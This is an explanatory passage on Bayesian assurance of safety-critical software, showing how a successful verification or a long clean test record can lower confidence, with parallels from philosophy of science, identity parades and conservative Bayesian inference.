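After clean tests, passing verification lowers confidence if and only if the ratio is below one, which means P(V | T, safe) is less than P(V | T, unsafe). Among systems that pass the tests, the safe ones must be less likely than the unsafe ones to pass verification.

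In the reconstruction, 850 of the 79,970 safe systems pass verification, or about 1.1%. Before any tests, 30 of the 20,030 unsafe systems would also pass, or 0.15%, so a pass multiplies the odds that a system is safe by about 7. After the tests, only those 30 unsafe systems remain, and all of them pass verification. A pass now multiplies the odds by about 0.011, lowering them from 2,666:1 to 28:1.

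Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, recommends weighing evidence by this kind of comparison. He cites a measure from the statistician I. J. Good, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The weight of a second leg depends on what the assessor already knows. An assessor who measured the verification leg by itself and then multiplied the post-testing odds by 7 would get about 19,000 to 1, when the correct odds are 28 to 1.

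### How far confidence can fall

The condition also limits the damage. P(V | T, unsafe) is a probability, so it is at most one, and the ratio can't be smaller than P(V | T, safe):

lowest possible odds after both = odds after the tests × P(V | T, safe)

Confidence reaches this floor only if every unsafe system that passed the tests also passes verification. For an assessor who is 99% confident after the first leg, the floor depends on the second leg as follows:

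| Safe systems that would pass the second leg | Lowest possible confidence after both |
|---|---|
| 99% | 98.99% |
| 90% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 90.8% |
| 1% | 49.7% |

A leg that safe systems nearly always pass can therefore lower confidence only slightly, however many flaws it shares with the first. The assessor can calculate the floor on confidence without estimating how common shared flaws are, which is useful because nobody has found those flaws yet. Littlewood and Wright's example comes close to its floor. About 1.1% of the safe systems that pass the tests also pass verification, so doubt could have grown at most 92-fold, and it grew 88-fold.

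For a successful verification to cause a large fall from high confidence, the success must also be a surprise. An assessor who is nearly sure that the system is safe, and who believes that safe systems rarely pass verification, expects verification to fail. In the reconstruction, only 880 of the 80,000 systems that pass the tests also pass verification. An assessor with these beliefs would have put the chance of success at about 1%, and few people would pay for a proof attempt that unlikely to succeed.

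### What a failed verification would do

If a successful verification would lower confidence, a failed one would raise it, because safe systems would then be more likely than unsafe ones to fail. In the reconstruction, all 79,120 systems that pass the tests and fail verification are safe. With Littlewood and Wright's published figures, a failed verification would cut the doubt from 1 in 2,700 to less than 1 in 500,000.

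This gives a test of whether an assessor holds such beliefs. Suppose the tests are clean and the analysts then report that the verification failed. If that report would not make the assessor more confident that the pfd is below one in a thousand, the assessor can't consistently expect a successful verification to lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright say that a failed verification should reduce confidence, but in their example it raises confidence.

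In Rushby's illustration of the testing leg, confidence responds to test results as expected. He supposes that a correct system passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33% of the time. Confidence starts at about 98.5%, rises to 99.5% if the system passes and falls to 59% if it fails.

An assessor could have a reason to answer yes. Suppose almost all software contains small faults, and a sound verification would find them. If the analysts find some, their specification is good enough to reveal faults. If they find none, the system may be one of the rare perfect ones, but the specification may also be wrong in a way that hides every fault. However, the question has to concern only the bare report that verification failed, because in practice the analysts would know which fault they had found, and a dangerous fault would lower confidence whatever it implied about the specification.

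### Littlewood and Wright's own explanation

Littlewood and Wright attribute the reversal to doubt about the oracle. Clean tests make the assessor more suspicious of the oracle. Since the assessor believes that the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together, the assessor also becomes more suspicious of the specification. This undermines the verification leg, which depends on the specification. In his 2007 talk, Littlewood called this a "backstairs" chain of reasoning and described the reversal as "the big one" of two surprises.

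The intermediate beliefs that they publish show how much each step contributes:

| Evidence | Doubt about the specification | Doubt about the oracle | Doubt about the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034% | 0.033% | 20% |
| Clean tests | 0.042% | 0.043% | 0.037% |
| Successful verification | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Both | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.3% |

Clean tests increase doubt about the specification by only about a quarter, while verification increases it about a hundredfold, with or without the tests. After both legs, the assessor trusts the specification slightly more than after verification alone. The effect that Littlewood and Wright describe is real but far too small to explain an 88-fold increase in doubt about the claim.

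Verification still lowers confidence after a small change to the reconstruction that stops the tests from casting doubt on the oracle or the specification. Suppose a wrong oracle rejects a fifth of all systems, so that 24 of the 30 flawed systems pass the tests instead of all 30. A correct oracle also passes about four fifths of the systems it judges, so clean tests no longer change belief in either the oracle or the specification. Confidence is then 99.97% after the tests and falls to 97.3% after verification, because 850 perfect systems and 24 flawed ones remain.

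The link between specification and oracle still matters, for a different reason. If the oracle had been right in the 30 cases where the specification was wrong, the tests would have caught those systems, and no unsafe system would have passed both legs. The reversal can happen only if some shared flaws are there from the start, but the tests don't have to make them seem more likely.

The small shift in belief goes against Bloomfield and Littlewood's earlier expectation that clean tests would increase trust in the specification, but they meant tests judged against what the engineers actually wanted.

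### Single legs that lower confidence

A favourable result can also lower confidence when it is the only evidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 0.99583 to 0.66803. In another, a successful verification reduces it from 0.99972 to 0.77064. The arithmetic is the same as in a reversal, although these examples don't count as reversals because neither result is a supporting leg.

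In the testing example, the assessor is almost sure that the system is safe but expects a pfd of about 1 in 2,500. Such a system would typically fail about seven times in 17,921 tests. A run with no failures is therefore surprising, and Littlewood and Wright describe a low pfd and a defective oracle as rival explanations for it. Of a million such systems, about 995,800 are safe, but only 8,200 of these pass the tests. About 4,200 are unsafe, and nearly all of them pass because their oracles are defective. Later work on long test runs addressed this problem.

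The verification example is closer to the reversal. Of a million systems, all but 284 are safe, but only about 955 of the safe ones pass verification, while all 284 unsafe ones do. The assessor starts with a confidence of 0.9997 and becomes less confident when a system passes. In the main example, the assessor has almost the same confidence, 0.9996, after seeing the clean tests, and a successful verification lowers it in the same way. In effect, the tests have turned verification from a supporting leg into a non-supporting one. Whether a leg is supporting depends on what the assessor already knows, so an assessor who checks each leg only against the initial beliefs will not notice that adding it can lower confidence.

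### Adding tests to a verification

Littlewood and Wright also looked for the opposite case, in which both legs are supporting but adding clean tests to a successful verification lowers confidence. They found no such case, and they conjecture that it is impossible in their model as long as a wrong specification makes a high pfd more likely.

The four groups in the reconstruction suggest why. Suppose that verification passes every perfect system and every flawed one, and also lets through a small share of the others, whether they are safe or plainly unsafe. Verification is then a supporting leg only if

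safe but imperfect systems ÷ perfect systems < plainly unsafe systems ÷ flawed systems

In the reconstruction, these ratios are about 81 and 667. All the perfect and flawed systems pass the tests, and the plainly unsafe ones fail. Even if every safe but imperfect system also failed, the tests could lower confidence after verification only if the inequality were reversed, and it can't hold in both directions. This argument covers only the simplified version, and Littlewood and Wright offer no proof for the full model.

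Tests can still add almost nothing as a second leg. In one example, confidence starts at 0.59125. Verification alone raises it to 0.67018, and 19,921 clean tests alone raise it to 0.70759, but the two together give 0.67025, less than 0.0001 above verification alone. Littlewood and Wright use the example to show how little the tests add, but it also contains a second reversal. An assessor who started with the tests would see confidence drop from 0.708 to 0.670 when the verification succeeded.

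They do have a proof for one special claim, that the system is perfect. In their model a perfect system always passes its tests, whether the oracle is right or wrong. A perfect system that passes verification is therefore certain to pass both legs, which gives:

P(perfect | V, T) = P(perfect and V) ÷ P(V and T) ≥ P(perfect and V) ÷ P(V) = P(perfect | V)

The inequality holds because passing both legs can't be more likely than passing verification. The same steps without V show that clean tests alone never lower confidence in perfection. The theorem is also a special case of the limit on how far confidence can fall, because the odds can't fall at all if every system that satisfies the claim passes a leg.

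The theorem does not cover verification as the second leg, because a perfect system sometimes fails verification. Adding verification could therefore lower the odds of perfection, but by no more than the share of perfect systems that fail it. A fall would be very unlikely in an example like the main one. In that example, confidence that the system is perfect rises from about 1% after the tests to about 96% after both legs, while confidence that its pfd is below one in a thousand falls. Any perfect system meets the pfd claim, so that claim is always at least as probable as perfection, and after both legs the two are almost equally probable.

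### How realistic the beliefs are

Littlewood and Wright say their results largely leave open whether reversals will occur when real experts judge real systems. They concede that some beliefs in the main example seem unlikely, especially the near-certainty that the specification is correct. They also mention the pfd curves, which are concentrated at one, meaning failure on every demand. In his talk, Littlewood said he was "not sure" whether such results could occur in practice, but found it "difficult to justify ruling this out". He thought the model's simplifications did not cause them, but was not sure of that either.

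The beliefs about the pfd are also strange at both extremes. More than half of the plainly unsafe systems fail on at least 999 of every 1,000 demands, so engineers would notice as soon as they switched one on. The published figures also imply that most imperfect systems with a correct specification have a pfd below 10⁻²⁰. Such a system would probably never fail if it were called on once a second for the age of the universe. Yet it counts as imperfect in the model, and verification against a correct specification would almost certainly reject it.

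The basic pattern, in which most safe systems are imperfect, is much easier to believe. Littlewood reports that one fault per thousand lines of code counts as first class even in safety-critical industries. A Ministry of Defence study of the software in the C-130J transport aircraft estimated 1.4 safety-critical faults per thousand lines. Such software can still be reliable, because many faults rarely cause failures. In a 1980s study of large IBM programs, Adams found that more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A verification that covered everything and never missed a fault would reject most such programs.

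Extreme beliefs are also unnecessary for a reversal, although they make a large one possible. The condition applies equally to Littlewood and Wright's milder examples, including the one in which the specification and oracle become more likely to be wrong together as their covariance grows:

| Example | Safe systems that pass verification after clean tests | Unsafe systems that do | Doubt after the tests | Doubt after both |
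|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of 0.06 | 79% | 65% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Covariance of 0.16 | 83% | 99.6% | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| 19,921 clean tests | 70% | 83% | 29.2% | 33.0% |
| 10,006 clean tests | 1.1% | 99.6% | 0.037% | 3.3% |

The second and third examples are also reversals, though neither assumes near-certainty about the specification, which has an 80% chance of being correct in the second and a 57% chance in the third. Doubt rises only slightly in both, as it must under the limit when most safe systems pass verification. The second example assumes that the oracle is correct exactly when the specification is, which Littlewood and Wright find unbelievable. But a covariance just above 0.10 is enough to produce a small reversal in that example.

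Littlewood and Wright also ask how much their surprising results depend on the conservative assumption that a wrong specification or oracle passes every system. The main example hardly depends on it. If a wrong specification passed only half of the flawed systems, 15 would remain beside the 850 perfect ones, and confidence would still fall from 99.96% to 98.3%. In the reconstruction, confidence stops falling only when a wrong specification passes fewer than about 1.1% of the flawed systems. The example with a covariance of 0.16 depends more on the assumption. Verification would raise confidence in that example if a wrong specification passed fewer than about 78% of systems.

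The second leg also becomes more likely to lower confidence as the first gets better at catching everything except the shared flaws. With Bloomfield and Rushby's less extreme figures for the oracle, 1,000 of the 20,000 plainly unsafe systems in the reconstruction would pass the tests, along with 9 of the 30 flawed ones. Verification would then have many unsafe systems left to remove, and it would raise confidence from 98.8% to 99.0%.

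The model also leaves out repair, because it gives each system only one attempt at verification. In practice, analysts who find a fault usually report it, the programmers correct it, and the analysts try again. If nearly every safe system eventually passes, P(V | T, safe) is close to one and confidence can hardly fall. The faults found along the way are also evidence that the specification can expose mistakes. The worrying case is a verification that succeeds at the first attempt on software of a kind that normally contains faults.

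Asking experts for their beliefs would not easily settle how common reversals are. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, report that experts find it hard to fully describe their uncertainty about a pfd. Even one or two points, such as 90% confidence that it is below one in a thousand, are hard to obtain. The main example needs twelve numbers, some to six significant figures, and Littlewood and Wright found them by computer search.

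The condition for a reversal involves only two probabilities, and Rushby thinks people find probabilities of this kind easier to judge than confidence itself. P(V | T, safe) depends mostly on how often good software passes this kind of verification, which past projects may help to estimate. P(V | T, unsafe) is harder to judge, because the assessor has to imagine an unsafe system that has already passed thousands of tests and ask what could have gone wrong.

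## The same effect in philosophy of science and forensic statistics

Reversals can occur without specifications, oracles or other features peculiar to Littlewood and Wright's network. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to build a logic of evidence out of probability theory, published an example in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), 57 years before theirs. Salmon (1975), in *Confirmation and Relevance*, retold it because he thought few people had appreciated its consequences.

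### Carnap's chess tournament

Ten people play in a chess tournament, and each is equally likely to win:

| | Local players | Players from out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

The hypothesis is that a man wins. Five of the ten players are men, so its probability starts at 1/2. News that a local player has won raises it to 3/5, because three of the five local players are men. News that a junior has won, on its own, also raises it to 3/5. But if both reports are true, the winner is one of the three local juniors, only one of whom is a man, so the probability falls to 1/3.

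Each piece of news is a supporting leg, and adding either one to the other causes a reversal. In Littlewood and Wright's main example, confidence after both legs was still well above its starting value, but here the two legs together leave the hypothesis less probable than it was before any evidence. The table meets the condition for a reversal because all the local women are juniors, while only one in three local men is.

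Salmon imagines two scientists who test the same hypothesis in separate laboratories and both get favourable results. They can't conclude that the two results together favour the hypothesis. In his view, knowing only that some evidence raises a probability isn't enough to determine what happens to it when more evidence arrives. He recommends working with at least rough numbers.

Salmon also gives a stronger case than the ace of hearts. Evidence for a hypothesis can count against something that follows from it, contrary to a rule the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed in 1945. In Salmon's counterexample, a patient has a 50% chance of bacterial pneumonia, a 50% chance of viral pneumonia and a 2% chance of both, so the probability of pneumonia of some kind is 98%. A test for the rare double infection then comes back positive. The probability of each type rises to 90%, but the probability of pneumonia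 falls to 91%, because most patients with a false positive have neither type. Littlewood and Wright's main example has the same pattern, in that the evidence raises the probability of perfection but lowers the probability of the pfd claim, which follows from perfection.

Salmon admitted that he had no real example of such effects from the history of science, but he still thought they mattered. If they never occur in practice, he argued, scientists must know more about their evidence than that each piece is favourable, and he wanted to find out what else they knew.

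### One instrument or two

The variety-of-evidence thesis is that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Regulators who ask for two different legs rely on a similar idea. Bovens and Hartmann tested the thesis in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), using a model they used again in a 2003 book.

In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument always reports the truth. An unreliable one is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. Suppose an instrument has given one positive report. Bovens and Hartmann ask whether a second positive report is worth more if it comes from the same instrument or from a separate one of the same quality. The same instrument is better whenever

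(1 − r) × (1 − a) > 1/2

The left-hand side is the probability that an instrument is unreliable and gives a negative report.

For example, let r and a both be 20%, which makes the left-hand side 0.64, and let the hypothesis have a prior probability of 50%. In the simplest version of the model, where instruments report directly on the hypothesis, one positive report raises its probability to 69%. A second positive report raises it to 88% if it comes from the same instrument, but only to 84% if it comes from a separate one. A randomiser would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so the repeat is good evidence that the instrument works, and the chance that it is reliable rises from 20% to 76%. When the two reports come from separate instruments, the chance that each is reliable rises only to 46%.

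This is a weaker failure than a reversal, because both kinds of second evidence being compared raise confidence above the 69% that the first report gave.

Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like randomisers. He imagines an economist who computes the correlation between the length of unemployment benefits and the unemployment rate, as evidence that long benefits cause unemployment. The correlation may be misleading because something else causes both. Running the same command on the same data again will return the same number, but nobody would treat the agreement as a sign that the method is sound.

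Claveau therefore replaced the randomisers with biased sources, some of which always report for the hypothesis and others always against it. This is closer to Littlewood and Wright's wrong oracle, which passes every system. A second report from the same source now adds nothing, so in the example above the probability stays at 69%, while a report from a separate source still raises it to 84%. With this change, a fully independent source always supports the hypothesis more than a repeat from the same source does.

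Claveau found exceptions when he allowed sources to be partly independent, but only if each source had less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (2020), Landes showed that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that the exceptions disappear under a simpler measure. But the thesis fails again in Landes and Barbara Osimani's model in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), in which reliable sources sometimes make mistakes and unreliable ones lean towards positive reports. So whether variety helps depends on how sources go wrong, which an assessor may not know.

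### A second report on a different matter

Evidence can also vary in what it is about. In Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2019), each report concerns a consequence of the hypothesis, something that is more likely to hold if the hypothesis is true. The second report can concern the same consequence as the first or a different one. Sources are reliable or biased, as in Claveau's earlier model.

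In one of their examples, a single source checks two different consequences. It has a 75% chance of being reliable and about an 8% chance of being biased in favour of the hypothesis. Each consequence holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. Out of 10,000 cases in which the hypothesis is true and 10,000 in which it is false, the source gives positive reports in the following numbers:

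| | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report positive, reliable source | 2,475 | 75 | |
| First report positive, biased source | 825 | 825 | |
| First report positive, total | 3,300 | 900 | 79% |
| Both reports positive, reliable source | 817 | 1 | |
| Both reports positive, biased source | 825 | 825 | |
| Both reports positive, total | 1,642 | 826 | 67% |

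Either report alone would raise the probability from 50% to 79%, but the two together raise it only to 67%, so adding the second report lowers confidence. This reversal works like the one with testing and verification. A true hypothesis often lacks the second consequence, so the second report rules out most of the cases in which the hypothesis is true and the source is reliable, but none of those in which the hypothesis is false and the source is biased. The source is also fairly trustworthy, so the effect can occur even with evidence that an assessor would take seriously.

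Claveau and Grenier present the example as a failure of the variety-of-evidence thesis, since repeating the first check would have left the probability at 79%. In their model, a repeat from the same source doesn't change the probability, so any second report that does worse than a repeat lowers the probability. Every failure of this type is therefore a reversal. These failures make up 28% of the possible combinations of the model's four parameters. This is not an estimate of how often reversals happen, because real cases may not be spread evenly over the combinations.

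When each consequence has its own independent source, a second positive report always raises confidence. The thesis still fails in 18% of combinations, but only in the sense that checking a different consequence raises confidence less than checking the same one again. Bovens and Hartmann had found the same contrast with randomisers: a second positive report on a new consequence can lower confidence if it comes from the same instrument, but not from an independent one.

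The failures in both percentages occur only when the consequence is more likely to be absent if the hypothesis is false than to be present if it is true. This is not unusual, and Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which more tests fit this pattern than the opposite one. Verification in Littlewood and Wright's main example is an extreme case because very few safe systems pass it.

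Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis holds only as a rule of thumb with exceptions. Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that two lines of evidence may use different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent, and that the physical or theoretical difference alone does not justify extra confidence.

### Unanimous witnesses

Confidence can also fall when all the evidence is of the same kind. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show this in *Too good to be true* with police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from a line of people that includes one suspect.

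They took their error rates from a 1994 experiment in which volunteers watched a simulated crime. When the culprit was in the line-up, 52% of the volunteers picked him out. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody. With six people in the line, Gunn and colleagues assume that an innocent suspect would be the one chosen about 13% of the time. They then add a small chance that the parade is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. Every witness at a biased parade picks the suspect with probability 90%, whether he is guilty or not. If the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty at the start, the model gives these probabilities of guilt:

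| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | No chance of bias | 1 in 10,000 parades biased | 1 in 100 parades biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

If one identity parade in 100 is biased, confidence peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95%. If one in 10,000 is biased, it peaks at five, and ten witnesses are less convincing than three.

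In the last column, a fourth identification is enough to lower the probability of guilt. About three quarters of the innocent suspects whom three witnesses have picked stood in a biased parade. After three identifications, a fourth witness will pick the suspect about 71% of the time if the suspect is innocent, but only about 54% of the time if the suspect is guilty. Each drop is small, because even at a fair parade a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time, so one more identification can at most roughly halve the odds of guilt, and the large fall comes from many identifications.

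A witness who disagrees can then raise confidence, as a failed verification did in Littlewood and Wright's example. If one parade in 100 is biased and ten witnesses have picked the suspect, the probability of guilt is 58.5%. It rises to about 75% if an eleventh witness does not pick the suspect, because the disagreement makes it more likely that the parade was fair.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges. At least 13 had to vote for conviction, but if all 23 did, the defendant went free. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty and 1% of trials are biased. At a fair trial, a judge votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, and at a biased trial 95% of both. The probability of guilt is then above 99.9% with 18 votes to convict, but 79% with 22 and 59% with 23. The Talmud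 gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court must delay its sentence in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Judges also talk to one another, so Gunn and colleagues don't expect their exact figures to be right.

The error rates for fair parades come from an experiment, but the frequency and strength of the bias are assumptions. Gunn and colleagues suspect that a bias rate below 1% is too optimistic. On the other hand, they assume a parade is either fair for every witness or badly biased for every witness, while the police might run it properly for some witnesses and not others.

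The fall in confidence also depends on biased results carrying no information. Gunn and colleagues illustrate this with a laboratory test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. If contamination makes the test useless, a long run of positive results eventually brings the probability of British origin back to 50%. If contamination only makes the test less accurate, confidence falls for a while, as contamination becomes the more likely explanation, and then rises again as the weaker evidence accumulates.

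Their last example is the Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographic programs often use to check that a number is prime. Each round rejects a composite number (one that is not prime) with probability at least 3/4, so 64 rounds should wrongly accept one with probability at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could change a single bit of the program and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion after a month in ordinary memory, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended limit. Further rounds cannot reduce that risk, but they cannot lower confidence either, because a prime number passes every round, just as a perfect system passes every test in Littlewood and Wright's model.

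## 2011 to 2023: clean test records that lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright found the twelve numbers behind their main example by computer search, so a sceptic could object that anyone who searches long enough for strange beliefs will find strange results. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, does not need hand-picked beliefs. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and an analyst reports the worst result given by any prior (a full set of starting beliefs about the pfd) consistent with those few.

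### What a few beliefs can support

Bishop and colleagues had Sizewell B in mind. During its assessment, some people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of a pfd below 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. Suppose an expert says only that the pfd has a probability x of being above y. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly y if it is not above y, and 1 if it is. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

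y × (1 − x) + x

To treat 1 in 1,000 as the system's true probability of failure on demand (pfd), the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too conservative to be useful. A few clean tests help a lot, because they rule out a pfd close to 1. An expert who is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005 has to assume a pfd of 0.0105 before any tests, but only 0.00057 after 50 clean tests. The figure never drops below 0.0005, because the expert has not ruled out a pfd of exactly that size.

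Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a worst-case prior does not describe the assessor's beliefs. It typically puts all the probability on a few pfd values, and which prior is worst depends on the question being asked. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that using the worst-case prior for one measure to assess another gives optimistic results.

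This caution requires more testing. In one of Salako and Muhammad's comparisons, an assessor who initially treats all values of the pfd as equally likely needs 4,602 clean demands to support a claim. An assessor who commits only to the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of the pfd needs 46,861. CBI gives the worst outcome consistent with the stated beliefs, which may be far from the typical one.

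### Tests that may be correlated

If the tests are independent, more clean results always raise worst-case confidence. But engineers often have reason to doubt that they are. A flight control system may fail repeatedly while the aircraft is in rough weather, or one failure may corrupt the software's memory and cause others.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, include such doubts in CBI. They use a model that Klotz published in 1973, which has two unknown quantities. One is the pfd, x. The other is λ, the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger than x, failures cluster together and so do successes, which is positive dependence. If λ is smaller, the results tend to alternate. The probability of n clean tests is:

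(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

For independent tests this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ, the formula that Littlewood and Wright used. When λ is 1, the system either passes all the tests or fails them all, so the formula becomes 1 − x for any number of tests. A system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests.

The assessor does not know λ, but states a probability φ1 that the dependence is negative and φ2 that it is positive. Salako and Zhao find that φ1 makes almost no difference when all the tests are clean, but φ2 can matter a great deal.

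### Confidence that rises and then falls

In the first example, the assessor is 75% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 100,000, which was the developers' goal. The safety claim is less strict and requires a pfd of at most 1 in 10,000.

In the worst case, every system that meets the goal has a pfd of exactly 1 in 100,000, and all the others have a pfd just above 1 in 10,000. The positive dependence is also perfect, and it occurs only among the unsafe systems. Suppose φ2 is 1%. Salako and Zhao's formula then gives these counts for 10,000 systems:

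| Clean tests | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems with independent tests that pass | Unsafe systems with fully correlated tests that pass | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 | 2,400 | 100 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 6,786 | 883 | 100 | 87.3% |
| 50,000 | 4,549 | 16 | 100 | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | 1,015 | 0 | 100 | 91.0% |
| 500,000 | 51 | 0 | 100 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.3% |

Confidence peaks at 97.5% after about 54,000 tests. After about 320,000, it is lower than it was before testing began. If the assessor had been certain that the tests were independent, confidence would have reached 99.6% after 50,000 tests and kept rising. With a φ2 of 5%, it would peak at 90% after about 36,000 tests. Both peaks are near the 46,000 clean tests that the usual calculation requires for this claim.

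Applying the condition for a reversal to one more test gives the turning point. A safe system in the table fails a test once in 100,000 times. An unsafe system fails ten times as often if its tests are independent, but never fails if its tests are fully correlated and it has passed so far. Once systems with fully correlated tests make up more than nine tenths of the remaining unsafe ones, a safe system is more likely than an unsafe one to fail the next test, so passing it lowers confidence.

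The limit on how far confidence can fall also applies here. A safe system passes 10,000 further tests about 90% of the time, so passing them can reduce the odds that a system is safe by at most about 10%. That would lower confidence only from its peak of 97.5% to 97.3%. A clean record can lower confidence substantially only if the test run is so long that most safe systems would fail at least one test.

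### How much depends on the worst case

Unsafe systems like the 100 in the last group are hard to picture because, taken literally, each would fail on every demand or on none. Salako and Zhao interpret such cases more broadly, as representing tests that are too easy or an oracle that misses failures.

The assumption that only unsafe systems have correlated tests matters more. If 1% of the safe systems and 1% of the unsafe ones have fully correlated tests instead, the overall φ2 is the same, but confidence rises above 99% and then drifts back towards its starting value of 75%. A very long clean record still lowers confidence from its peak, but no longer takes it below that starting value.

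Salako and Zhao find the same fall in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), where the assessor specifies a complete curve for the pfd, instead of crude beliefs about it, and leaves only the dependence open. They try three curves, which give the claim a prior confidence of 60%, 63% and 83%, and set φ1 and φ2 to 5%. For all three, worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then heads towards zero. They prove that this happens in their model for any continuous curve and any φ2 above zero. These are still worst cases, because the method places the positive dependence where it lowers confidence most.

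Small differences in φ2 can also have large effects. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that the pfd is at most 1 in 100,000, and then sees 100,000 clean tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, Salako and Zhao can support 99% confidence that the pfd is below 4.7 in 100,000. Their formula raises this bound to about 8 in 100,000 if φ2 is 0.25%, and to about 3,700 in 100,000 if φ2 is 0.27%.

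The jump is easier to see in whole numbers. Of 10,000 such systems, about 2,575 that meet the goal would pass the tests, so 99% confidence allows at most 26 unsafe ones to pass with them. A φ2 of 0.25% means 25 fully correlated systems and 0.27% means 27, a difference too small for any assessor to judge.

### When a failure leaves more confidence

A fully correlated system cannot fail just one test in a long series, so a single failure among many successes would rule out all 100 of these systems in the table. If all 10,000 systems took 500,000 tests, about 253 of the safe ones would fail exactly once, and practically none of the unsafe ones would. An assessor with these exact beliefs would be almost certain of the claim after one failure, but only 34% confident after none.

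Under CBI the gain comes more slowly, because the worst case changes with the evidence. After a failure, the worst case is that tests are strongly but not perfectly correlated, and many more successes are needed to make that unlikely. Salako and Zhao illustrate this with autonomous vehicles and a claim of at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. Worst-case confidence in the claim eventually falls if there are no failures but can approach certainty if there are a few, although much more driving is needed for each additional failure.

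If the failures are isolated and φ2 is at least as large as the prior confidence in the developers' goal, worst-case confidence is zero however far the vehicles travel. A failure doesn't help in the nuclear case either, where engineers would normally take the system offline, repair it and start a new series of tests.

### Systems that may have no faults

Salako and Zhao's nuclear example is a protection system simple enough that it might contain no faults at all. Write θ for the prior confidence that its pfd is zero, and b for the pfd that the claim allows. A fault-free system passes every test, so a longer series does not reduce the number of safe systems in the worst case. Worst-case confidence rises with each clean test and approaches:

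θ ÷ (θ + (1 − b) × φ2)

In their example, θ is 70% and b is 1 in 10,000. If φ2 is 1%, the limit is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or 98.6%. Out of 10,000 systems, about 7,000 fault-free ones and 100 fully correlated unsafe ones would remain, and further tests could not distinguish between them. To get above 99%, the assessor would need other evidence that brings φ2 below about 0.7%.

This resembles Littlewood and Wright's theorem that clean tests never lower confidence in perfection, but an assessor's actual confidence in the pfd claim can still fall. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 systems are fault-free, 9,800 have a pfd of 1 in 100,000, and 100 are unsafe with fully correlated tests. Confidence starts at 99% and falls towards 50% as the tests rule out the 9,800. The worst-case figure for the same θ and φ2, both 1%, rises towards 50%, but only because it starts as low as 1%.

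Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain how an assessor might come to believe that a system is fault-free, and how useful that belief is. They consider a one-out-of-two pair of channels, like the one at Sizewell B. Channel A is too complex for anyone to claim it has no faults. Channel B is so simple, and its designers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it is "possibly perfect", meaning it may never have a critical failure however long it runs.

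If B is perfect, the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. This gives:

pfd of the pair ≤ pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect

If A has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the pair's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. Unlike multiplying the two channels' pfds, this calculation does not require the channels to fail independently, because it allows for an imperfect B that fails whenever A does.

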